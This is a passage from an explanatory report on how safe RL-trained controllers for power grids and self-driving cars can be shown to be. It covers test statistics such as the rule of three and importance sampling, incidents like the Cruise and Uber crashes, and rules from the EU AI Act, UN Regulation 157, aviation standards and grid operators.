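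A controller can also try to recognise unfamiliar situations and hand over to a backup. One way is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much their outputs differ, since the outputs tend to be similar for familiar inputs. It is hard to choose how large a difference should trigger the handover. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 360 false alarms an hour. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more situations that need the backup. No detector can recognise a change that its sensors don't register, such as ice on the road before the tyres slip.

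The backup also has to be safe in the new situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. According to the 2024 investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, the software mistook the collision for a side impact. The robotaxi then pulled over, which is normally a sensible backup, and dragged her about 20 feet.

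### Equipment that changes

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes how particle accelerators drift because of temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling, while the simulator stays the same. Power grid feeders also change as households add solar panels and operators switch lines. A policy that was safe when installed can therefore become unsafe even if its software doesn't change.

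According to the survey, engineers can keep up by fitting the simulator to data from new measurement campaigns or by retraining the policy on a small amount of real data. On a feeder, they could estimate an inverter's effect by dividing the change in voltage by the change in reactive power. But if the controller makes only small adjustments, the estimate will be poor. If changing the reactive power by 0.05 units should move the voltage by 0.005 p.u., a measurement error of 0.002 p.u. makes the estimate wrong by 40%, and changes in the neighbours' demand add further errors. Larger test adjustments would give better estimates but push the voltage closer to its limits.

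The controller uses the old estimate until the new one arrives, so violations can occur in the meantime. Retraining also produces a new policy, and earlier tests may not apply to it. Recalibrating the filter's model without changing the policy avoids the second problem.

### Several controllers at once

Controllers that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose an inverter removes 70% of any voltage error at each step. Two such inverters acting on the same voltage remove 140%, so the voltage overshoots but still settles. Three remove 210%, which turns an error of 0.010 into −0.011 and then 0.0121, and the swings keep growing. A trial with one or two inverters would not reveal this instability. The stability conditions of Cui and colleagues prevent it by limiting all the inverters jointly, but someone must enforce those limits on every device, including those from other manufacturers.

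*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing game with two kinds of company that run a grid. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators, which manage demand for groups of customers, choose how much to consume. All of them lose when supply and demand differ. The study is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

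At each step, the program picks one operator at random. Unless a simulated communication failure has cut that operator off, it chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(T·u(a)), where u(a) is the operator's payoff from a and T sets how strongly it favours the best option. An operator chooses an action whose T·u is 5 below the best action's about 0.7% as often as the best one, so over 1,000 steps it will sometimes choose badly.

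The team gave "AI-enabled" operators one of four advantages: more options, faster decisions, more reliable communication, or a higher T. They tested one to twelve operators of each kind and ran each setting 50 times. Only having more options caused problems. In that case, AI-enabled operators could choose any action, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. With few AI-enabled operators, the overall score rose and stayed high. With many, it rose faster, but more runs then fell into a much worse equilibrium. An operator that can choose any action can make a large mistake that the next operator may be unable to compensate for.

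These operators did not use RL, because the program calculated the payoff of every available action directly instead of learning a policy from rewards. "AI" here is an assumption about what an operator can do. The original game already gave every operator all the options, so the experiment mostly shows that restricting operators to small steps makes this particular game more stable. Tapia and colleagues never combined more options with a higher T, although a capable AI system would presumably have both. They also couldn't fully reproduce the original game's results, and their model has no line overloads or cascades.

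In an article for general readers, RAND describes the work as simulations of "a working power grid" in which operators without AI struggled to respond. The paper describes a game in which the operators without AI had a steadying effect. Its results support a modest recommendation to limit how far any automated operator can move in one step. When the team restricted the AI-enabled operators in this way, the game no longer slid into the worse equilibrium, though the final score was lower than with a few unrestricted operators.

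### Deliberate disturbance of inputs

An attacker who can alter a grid controller's inputs may be able to make it violate limits, even if it passed tests with random noise. For example, if 100 readings influence a command equally, independent random errors mostly cancel and shift the command by about ten times the effect of one error. An attacker can choose errors that all push the command the same way, which shifts it by 100 times that effect.

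Developers can include disturbed inputs in training, as *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) does for feeders with a lot of solar power. An abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository reports that another defence eliminated all voltage violations in a simulated grid. That result applies only to the disturbances tested, and the same defence can fail against others. Run-time checks help against an attacker only if they use measurements that the attacker cannot alter.

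### The incident record

RL-trained controllers have crashed drones in experiments, including the races described earlier. The drones were small research aircraft, and the teams expected some crashes.

The evidence on larger systems is much more limited. Serious accidents with automated cars are well documented, including the Cruise collision and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Uber's software had not been designed to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Investigators attributed neither accident to RL. Developers reported no damage from the learned controllers in control centres, coal plants and motorway traffic, but most did not report how many violations or takeovers occurred.

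The lack of reports of learned controllers causing damage is weak evidence that they are safe, because few have had much authority over dangerous equipment. Where they have, operators, relays and filters correct many errors before they cause damage, and companies seldom publish near misses. Investigators may also name the faulty component without reporting how it was trained. If five learned controllers had caused damage, and each case had an independent 10% chance of becoming public with RL named as the cause, the chance of no such reports would still be 59%.

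## How much testing would show safety, and what regulators and operators ask for

If a controller fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n tests without a failure, statisticians can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If the rate were higher, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

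### What 5,000 clean tests rule out

Shi and colleagues tested a controller on a reduced model of the New England grid, and it cleared the voltage violations in all 5,000 final tests. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06% per case, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a controller that decides every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, would fail about 63 times a year.

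The figure of 63 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. The team would need about 315,000 tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a year. A single failure among the 5,000 tests would have raised the limit on the failure rate from 0.06% to about 0.095%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that real decisions resemble them, but neither is true here. The 5,000 tests covered only ten combinations of failed equipment. If the outcome depended entirely on which equipment had failed, the team would in effect have run ten tests, and ten tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%. The right limit is between 0.06% and 26%, depending on how much the patterns of demand and generation affect the outcome. The formula also assumes that the combinations were chosen at random, whereas the team picked varied and difficult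 ones.

Failures in real operation can also cluster. The grid at 12:05 looks much like the grid at 12:00, so a controller that fails once will often fail again five minutes later, and all 63 failures could happen in one stretch of just over five hours. The figure of 63 may be too high, because the tests were meant to start with voltages outside the limits, while many real decisions start from a healthy grid and need no correction. No number of clean tests can show how the controller would behave in conditions missing from the test set, such as the stuck breakers that this model could not represent.

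### Hundreds of millions of miles

Road deaths are so rare that this kind of proof is impractical. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's crash comparison covers 56.7 million driverless miles, about a fifth of the 275 million.

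It takes less driving to assess the risk of less severe events because they happen more often. Drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car's injury rate is no higher. A robotaxi company can therefore gather useful evidence about injuries long before it can do so for deaths.

Any large fleet will eventually have deaths, and estimating a death rate takes even longer than setting a limit on it. The relative uncertainty of a count x is about 1.96/√x, so measuring the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, demonstrating it would take about 5 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula, and even then the test would fail to detect the improvement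 about half the time.

The human benchmark is also less precise than it looks. It includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate, and excluding them lowers the human death rate and increases the required test distance. Many small crashes are never reported to the police, and the true number may be about twice the reported one. A company that records every minor collision will therefore look worse than it should if it compares itself with police reports.

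### Making dangerous situations common

Testers can avoid most of this driving by staging dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the added frequency. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 1% of those cases. Its crash rate from cut-ins is then one per million drives. If testers stage a cut-in on half of all drives, the car crashes once in 200 drives. But the test has made cut-ins 5,000 times as common, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. Dividing 1/200 by 5,000 gives the same rate of one per million.

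This method is called importance sampling. In general,

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ)·P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is everything that the surrounding traffic does on drive i, and c(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if not. P is the probability of that traffic in ordinary driving, and q is its probability in the test. The estimate is correct on average as long as q is above zero for every situation in which the car might crash.

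Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used RL to train a neural network that tests self-driving cars. The cars around the one being tested mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, and the network controls when one of them makes a dangerous maneuver. Crashes are so rare that an ordinary RL algorithm learned nothing from the data in a preliminary experiment. The team therefore trained only on moments when a crash was possible, discarding over 99% of the time steps in that experiment.

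On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed about once in 310 accelerated drives, compared with once in 6.3 million drives in natural traffic. After reweighting, the crash rate from the accelerated drives matched the natural rate within the precision of the tests. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 accelerated drives instead of 190 million natural ones.

The team then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while testing in natural traffic would have required over 20 million. Because the other vehicles were virtual, these tests provide little evidence of how well the car's sensors detect real ones.

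### What accelerated testing takes for granted

An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in almost every individual set of tests. Suppose the car in the first example also crashes whenever a rare object falls from a lorry, which happens once per million drives. Its true crash rate is then two per million. The designers didn't think of falling objects, so the test does not make them more common. Because cut-ins now make up half the test drives, the object appears in only one test per two million. In 10,000 tests, the team will see about 50 cut-in crashes and conclude that the rate is one per million, which looks well supported. There is a 99.5% chance that the object never appears and the estimate is half the true rate. In the remaining cases, the estimate jumps to about 200 per million.

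Feng, Sun and colleagues found that one way of training their test traffic produced an environment that underestimated the crash rate. They could detect the error because they had simulated hundreds of millions of natural drives for comparison. A company using the method to avoid running those simulations would not have them to check against. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) warns that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenes because the weights vary so much.

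The result also depends on P, the model of ordinary traffic. The model used in 2023 covers moving vehicles and road shape but not weather. It is based on recorded driving, which contains few crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) therefore adds human errors to the simulated traffic and assumes that the crashes caused by an error are proportional to how often people make that error. This is reasonable when one mistake is enough to cause a crash, but if a crash requires both drivers to make the same kind of mistake, doubling the error rate would quadruple the crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) compares the simulated crash rate with five years of crash records from Michigan. This is a useful check, but a model can match the total crash rate and still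 get the mix of situations wrong.

Another approach is to choose a few test cases from real driving. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, started from about 56,000 recorded segments, including 90 crashes, and selected 118 that cover both routine and unusual driving. Each case is weighted so that the results can be converted into a score relative to human drivers, where 2.5 means 2.5 times as risky. But they left out crashes that involved only one vehicle, partly because human error causes most of them. This excludes the kind of crash a learned controller would have if it misjudged the grip on snow and slid off the road.

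Errors in the traffic simulation also carry over into the results of all these methods. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that differences between simulated and real drives can make a test's result unreliable.

Grid engineers could also use importance sampling, by simulating line failures far more often than they occur and weighting the results by the real failure rates in outage records. Those records give usable probabilities for single failures but almost none for a sequence like the Iberian collapse.

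### The EU's AI Act

Regulators mostly ask for sound design, documentation and supervision, not for a measured failure rate. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The system's provider must manage risks throughout its life, keep logs and technical documentation, and make sure a person can oversee and stop it. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness but sets no numerical threshold. For critical infrastructure, providers assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

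The inverter controller might not count as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect equipment or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to work. This description fits a learned safety filter better than a policy that reduces losses, even though the policy creates the danger. But the Act's general definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a policy that sets voltages.

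These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Cars and aircraft remain under their own approval laws.

### Rules for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention. It first applied up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h. It sets concrete tests of behaviour. When a slower car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

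v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The rule applies in the same way to a learned controller and a hand-written one. The UN forum responsible for it planned a vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation, under which manufacturers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

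The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years with 100 cars driving nonstop. Manufacturers can't do that before launch, so the rules let them combine simulation, track tests, road tests and audits.

### Why aviation relies on a monitor and a backup

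Certification guidance for large airliners sets the limit for a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a design meets this limit would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore have to rely on analysis of the design.

For software too complex to verify, that argument can rely on run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Compliance is voluntary unless an aviation authority accepts the standard as a way to meet its rules.

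This arrangement reduces the number of tests needed. By the rule of three, proving by tests alone that a controller fails at most once per million decisions takes 3 million tests without a failure. Suppose instead that the policy makes at most one unsafe proposal per 1,000 decisions and the monitor misses at most one in 1,000 unsafe proposals. The combined rate is again one per million, but supporting it takes only about 3,000 clean tests of each part. The tests of the monitor must use the kind of unsafe proposals that the policy actually makes. Multiplying the two rates is wrong if a faulty voltmeter misleads both parts at once.

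Rules for learned components are less mature. The European aviation regulator's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves RL to a later edition.

### What grid operators say they want

NERC, which writes mandatory reliability standards for the North American transmission grid, holds operators responsible for meeting them, whatever software they use. Certified staff must run the control room, and transmission operators must ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC's non-binding policy advice to the US Department of Energy, focuses on how AI could support reliability as the grid changes.

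Operators are interested in AI but want people to keep control. PJM runs the transmission grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), rules out autonomous operation and writes that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". He lists uses that don't need a policy that acts on equipment, including planning outages, forecasting, checking the health of transformers and training operators. A tool already in use, which reviews applications to connect new power stations, doesn't need one either.

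ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is more enthusiastic in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), crediting these techniques with a proven ability to improve real-time decisions and reduce risks to reliability. But this claim covers machine learning in general, and a good demand forecast is no evidence that a learned controller respects voltage limits. Between 2022 and 2024, a working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied AI from control-room operators' point of view, including problems such as data overload and mental load, which advisory tools could ease.

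The New England operators who worked with Shi and colleagues worried more specifically about wrong grid data, lost lines, small changes to the system after training, and needless switching. A low average failure rate would not address any of these worries, because each is about what happens when conditions change. An operator could reasonably ask for separate results for each condition.

It therefore makes sense that Su and colleagues advise against uses such as relay protection and the most critical dispatch decisions. A relay acts too fast for anyone to review its decision first or for a filter to simulate much. Serious faults on any one line are also rare, so a learned relay would need many years to build a record. In dispatch, an optimiser can explicitly check every limit in its model, and a learned policy would have to offer a large gain to justify giving that up.

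Voltage control, which they consider suitable, is a harder case. An operator can cap how far each inverter's output moves, but that alone does not keep the voltage within its band. Suitability therefore depends on the feeder's spare reactive power and backup, as well as on the type of task.

### The case for less caution

Waiting for proof of safety can also lead to deaths. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, about 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads. They called for new ways of testing and rules that change as evidence comes in, rather than for keeping automated cars off the road. In 2017 Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, modelled many possible futures and found that allowing cars slightly safer than the average driver usually saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. This result depends on the cars being safer than the average driver when they are introduced, which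 the first few hundred million miles cannot fully establish.

Some in the power industry make a similar argument. At the PJM summit that Khan describes, speakers warned that caution must not prevent action. Le Xie, a PJM board member who co-wrote the review by Su and colleagues, called for "responsible optimism". Existing methods also fail. In East China, the established rule for sharing a power shortfall left lines overloaded in every simulated case, and conventional safeguards in Spain failed to stop a blackout. A learned controller that fails 63 times a year would be an improvement if the present method fails 200 times.

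That comparison favours cars more than grids. A car crash usually harms a few people, and insurers and police have recorded millions of crashes, so a company can compare its fleet with the known crash rate of human drivers. A grid failure can affect millions of people at once, and the gains measured so far for learned grid control are mostly energy savings of a few percent. A grid operator can also collect evidence without taking the risk, by having a policy calculate its settings for a year without applying them. The Jiangsu prototype apparently did this for six weeks. A year of this would produce over 100,000 decisions on real data, including any storms and outages, although errors in the power-flow model would remain hidden.
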